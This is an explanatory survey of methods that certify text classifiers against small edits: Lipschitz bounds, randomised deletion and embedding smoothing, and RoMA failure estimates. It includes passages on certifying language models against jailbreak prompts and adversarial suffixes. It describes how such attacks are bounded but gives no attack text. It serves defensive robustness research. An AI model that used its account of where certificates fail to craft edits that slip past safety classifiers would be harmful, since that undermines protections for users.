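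Ordinary training makes L far too large for this to work. On short film reviews, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with 86% to 89% accuracy, but could not certify any of the reviews. L was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how they measured vector lengths. They therefore divided each layer's output by its bound during training, which keeps L at or below 1. Accuracy then fell to between 63% and 67%, compared with about 56% for a classifier that always gives the same label.

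The next table gives results on test texts for the versions that did best at distance 2. "Correct at distance 1" comes from trying every single-character edit. The proved figures count texts that the classifier labels correctly and LipsLev certifies.

| Texts | Correct on unaltered texts | Correct at distance 1 | Proved at distance 1 | Proved at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
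| Short film reviews | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Long film reviews | 69.6% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 6.8% |
| Fake news (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

On news topics, LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit. It proved robustness for fewer texts than are actually robust because it assumes that every edit has the largest possible effect at every layer. At distance 2 there are too many edited texts to try them all, so the true share of robust texts is somewhere between the 13.9% that LipsLev proved robust and the 46.5% that survived an attack.

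The maximum safe radius of a text is the largest radius at which no allowed change flips the label. Other researchers also bound this radius from both sides, using a proof for the lower bound and a successful attack for the upper bound. Earlier proofs by La Malfa, Wu and colleagues show that it is at least one replaced word for some long film reviews. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Sun and Ruan, whose upper and lower bounds for replaced words hold with a stated probability.

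LipsLev does not work for transformers, so it cannot be used on current language models. The attention layers in a standard transformer have no finite Lipschitz bound, and a tokenizer can turn a one-letter edit into several changed tokens. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still describes LipsLev as a method for convolutional classifiers.

*On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau, 2023) proves bounds for the step that turns a text into a vector. It measures the change to the text by Hamming distance. If s words change in a text of T words, the vector moves by at most the following amounts.

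| Method | Largest movement |
|---|---|
| Listing the word embeddings one after another | greatest distance between two embeddings × √s |
| TF-IDF | 4 × m × v × s/T |
| doc2vec | constant × s/T, if s/T is small enough |

TF-IDF scores each word by its share of the text, multiplied by a weight that is higher for words found in few documents. In the formula, m is the number of times the most repeated word occurs and v is the highest weight. doc2vec finds the vector that best helps a small model predict the words of the text. Changing a word changes this optimisation problem, so Catellier and colleagues gradually turn the old problem into the new one and bound how far the solution moves.

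These bounds can be loose. For a 100-word text with m = 5 and v = 6.9, the TF-IDF bound for replacing one word is 1.38. But the replacement changes only two entries of the vector, each by at most 0.069, so the vector moves by no more than 0.098. To certify a label, a tester would also need a Lipschitz bound for the classifier that takes the vector as input.

For TF-IDF and doc2vec, the limit on how far a text's vector can move shrinks as the text gets longer. Experiments with film reviews matched this prediction. LipsLev also certified longer texts more often, and the news items it certified averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the others.

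### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box, so it works with transformers. It makes many noisy copies of a text, runs the model on each, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies only to that label, not to the result of a single run of the model on the original text.

*RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version that creates the noise by deleting items at random, which gives certificates for edit distance. It was first used to detect malicious software, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues extended it to text with any number of labels. Their method works as follows:

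1. Delete each word with probability p, say 0.9, and classify what remains.
2. Repeat this for thousands of copies and record how often each label wins.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound a on the share of the top label and an upper bound b on the share of the runner-up.
4. Find the largest number of edits r that cannot reverse their order.

Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all r of them, and what remains is the same as if the attacker had done nothing. The attack can therefore change the share of any label by at most 1 − pʳ. In the worst case the top label loses this much and the runner-up gains it, so the top label still wins if

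a − b > 2(1 − pʳ), which gives r < log(1 − (a − b)/2) / log p.

With p = 0.9, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the right-hand side is log 0.6 / log 0.9 ≈ 4.8, so the radius is four words. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that insertions and deletions weaken the guarantee no more than replacements do, so the same radius holds for Levenshtein distance in words. This is possible because random deletion can leave the same words in texts of different lengths.

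Even a unanimous vote (a = 1 and b = 0) has a limited radius r, because pʳ must be above 0.5. This allows at most 3 edits at p = 0.8, 6 at p = 0.9 and 13 at p = 0.95. Raising p allows a larger radius but leaves the model with fewer words in its input. At p = 0.9, all four words of "the film is good" are deleted in 66% of the copies.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, with 4,000 copies per certificate. Each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence. They compared the method with RanMASK, which replaces words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them. Masking doesn't change the length of the text, so RanMASK's certificates cover only Hamming distance.

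| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with deletion | Median radius, deletion | Median radius, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Long film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 7 |

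The results for spam and unreliable news used p = 0.9, so the median radius of 6 words was the highest possible. Raising p to 0.95 increased the median to 10 words on both. Film reviews are as long as the emails but have a much smaller radius, probably because a review's verdict can depend on a few words.

A Levenshtein ball contains more texts than a Hamming ball of the same radius. For satirical news, the median certified set contained more than 10⁵⁴ texts with deletion and about 10⁴⁷ with masking. Nearly all of these texts are nonsense, so the counts mainly reflect the size of the vocabulary.

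*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, so that the expected number left is roughly constant for texts of above-average length. This increased the average radius by more than 50% across four datasets. The gain was smaller on Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, where the average radius rose from 0.75 to 0.99 words. Accuracy on Yelp was 57%, compared with 69% for RoBERTa without smoothing.

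### From an embedding ball to real sentences

Smoothing can also add random noise to the embeddings. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ, the certificate is a ball with straight-line radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)),

where a and b are again the bounds on the shares of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, R is about 1.28σ. In the toy model, σ = 0.3 gives a radius of 0.38, which includes no replacement for "good", since "nice" is 0.5 away. With σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64, which includes "nice" and excludes "bad", but only if the vote is as decisive under the stronger noise.

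Inserting a word creates a larger gap. Adding "honestly" to the start of "the film is good" moves every later word along by one position. Comparing the embeddings position by position then gives five differences, although only one word is new. If each difference has length 1, the total distance is √5 ≈ 2.2. For an insertion at the start of a 100-word text, the distance is about 10.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, deal with this by separating changes of position from changes of embedding. They use a different kind of noise for each of four operations:

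- For synonyms, noise that makes similar words more likely as replacements.
- For reordering, random changes of position.
- For insertions, Gaussian noise in the embeddings.
- For deletions, randomly setting word embeddings to zero.

The reported certified accuracy averages 81.7% across three datasets, using BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network. Each operation has its own radius, so this average does not correspond to any single limit on edits.

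Huang, Marchant and colleagues argue that Text-CRS gives no guarantee under full edit distance for texts of more than two words. This is compatible with the 81.7% because an edit-distance certificate of radius 1 has to cover every possible replacement, insertion and deletion of one word, while Text-CRS covers only some of them. A tester should therefore compare certificates by the texts they cover, since the same "certified accuracy" can refer to very different sets of texts.

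### Certificates for larger language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so in principle it can certify a model of any size. In practice, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that standard smoothing can take tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, and that it applies to classification rather than generated text. A tester therefore has to reduce each free-form answer to a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", before counting how often each label occurs.

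In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove robustness for harmful requests. They replace tokens at random, have a language model clean up the result, and pass it to a model or a detector. To find the worst case, they imagine a classifier that succeeds only on noisy texts that are likely to come from the original prompt and unlikely to come from the altered one. This becomes a knapsack problem, like filling a bag with the items that have the best ratio of value to weight. The certificates cover an average of 2.02 replaced tokens, or an added suffix of about 6.5 tokens.

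The largest model in this group of certificates is probably ChatGPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, certify it with a method that takes meaning into account:

1. A language model shortens the input to its most important words.
2. A program makes 1,000 variants by replacing random words with synonyms.
3. It groups the variants by their embeddings and keeps only the largest group, on the assumption that these variants have kept the meaning.
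4. ChatGPT-3.5 labels the remaining variants, and the majority wins.

The average certified radius was 1.58 words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news topics and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RanMASK reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened inputs.

The guarantee is harder to interpret than the one for random deletion because its radius counts changes to the shortened input. If changing one word in the original text leads the language model to keep different words, the shortened input can change in several places, which the certificate does not account for. An altered word can also affect the noisy copies, because its synonyms may differ from those of the word it replaced.

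The formula includes a factor γ for this second problem. If the noise keeps s of n words, and the attacker changes d words, the top label has to lead by more than

2γ × (1 − C(n−d, s)/C(n, s)).

The part in brackets is the probability that at least one changed word is among those kept. Wang and colleagues define γ as a number from 0 to 1 that represents how stably the replacements restore the meaning, but they don't state in the main text which value they used. The value matters because, with n = 20, s = 2 and a lead of 0.8, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 increases the radius from 4 words to 10.

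In their mathematics result, Wang and colleagues use noise that takes meaning into account, but they state their guarantee for a Hamming ball, which allows any replacement. A radius of 1 would then mean that the model gives the same answer when "five apples" becomes "six apples", though the correct answer usually changes.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) narrows the set differently, by dividing the positions in a prompt into a structural part and a semantic part and counting only replacements in the semantic part. The certificate is exact for that set, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can edit the structural part.

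### Estimating the probability of failure

When a proof is out of reach, a tester can estimate how often random changes cause failures. Levy and colleagues adapted a method called RoMA to language models for this purpose. For each sentence, it works as follows:

1. Choose random positions in the sentence.
2. Look up the neighbours of each chosen word among the Word2Vec vectors and keep those with a similarity above 0.65.
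3. Make up to 1,000 variants and run the model on them.
4. Record the model's confidence in the runner-up label for each variant.
5. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation that may make them do so.
6. Use the fitted distribution to estimate the probability that the label changes.

Suppose there are two labels, and the runner-up's confidence averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The label changes when this confidence passes 0.5, which is three standard deviations above the average. The probability of this is about 0.13% if a normal distribution is fitted to the confidences. A tester would expect only one or two failures in 1,000 variants and might see none, so the fitted curve provides information that counting failures would miss. However, the estimate depends on the extreme end of the curve, where there are the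 fewest data points.

Levy and colleagues checked RoMA against an exact method on small networks with numerical inputs, and the results differed by at most 1%. In some cases the exact method had not finished after 24 hours, while RoMA took less than 16 minutes. An error of up to one percentage point is acceptable if a model fails on 5% of variants, but it is too large to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. The networks did not process text, so the comparison does not test the Word2Vec step.

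Levy and colleagues use one distance to define robustness and another in their experiments. They define robustness as the probability that the label stays the same for a random point in an L∞ ball of radius ε, where no coordinate changes by more than ε. In the experiments, they set ε = 0.35 and use 1 − ε = 0.65 as the minimum cosine similarity between words. This minimum does not limit the change in each coordinate. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine of 1, but their second coordinates differ by 2. The Word2Vec vectors may also differ from the tested model's embeddings, so a limit on Word2Vec similarity does not define a ball in the model's embedding space.

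The resulting score estimates what share of a particular collection of word swaps leaves the label unchanged. It depends on how the program chooses positions and neighbours, and does not measure the share of an L∞ ball. The collection can also include opposites. In the toy model, "bad" has a cosine of 0.89 with "good", well above 0.65, so RoMA would count a correct change of label as a failure.
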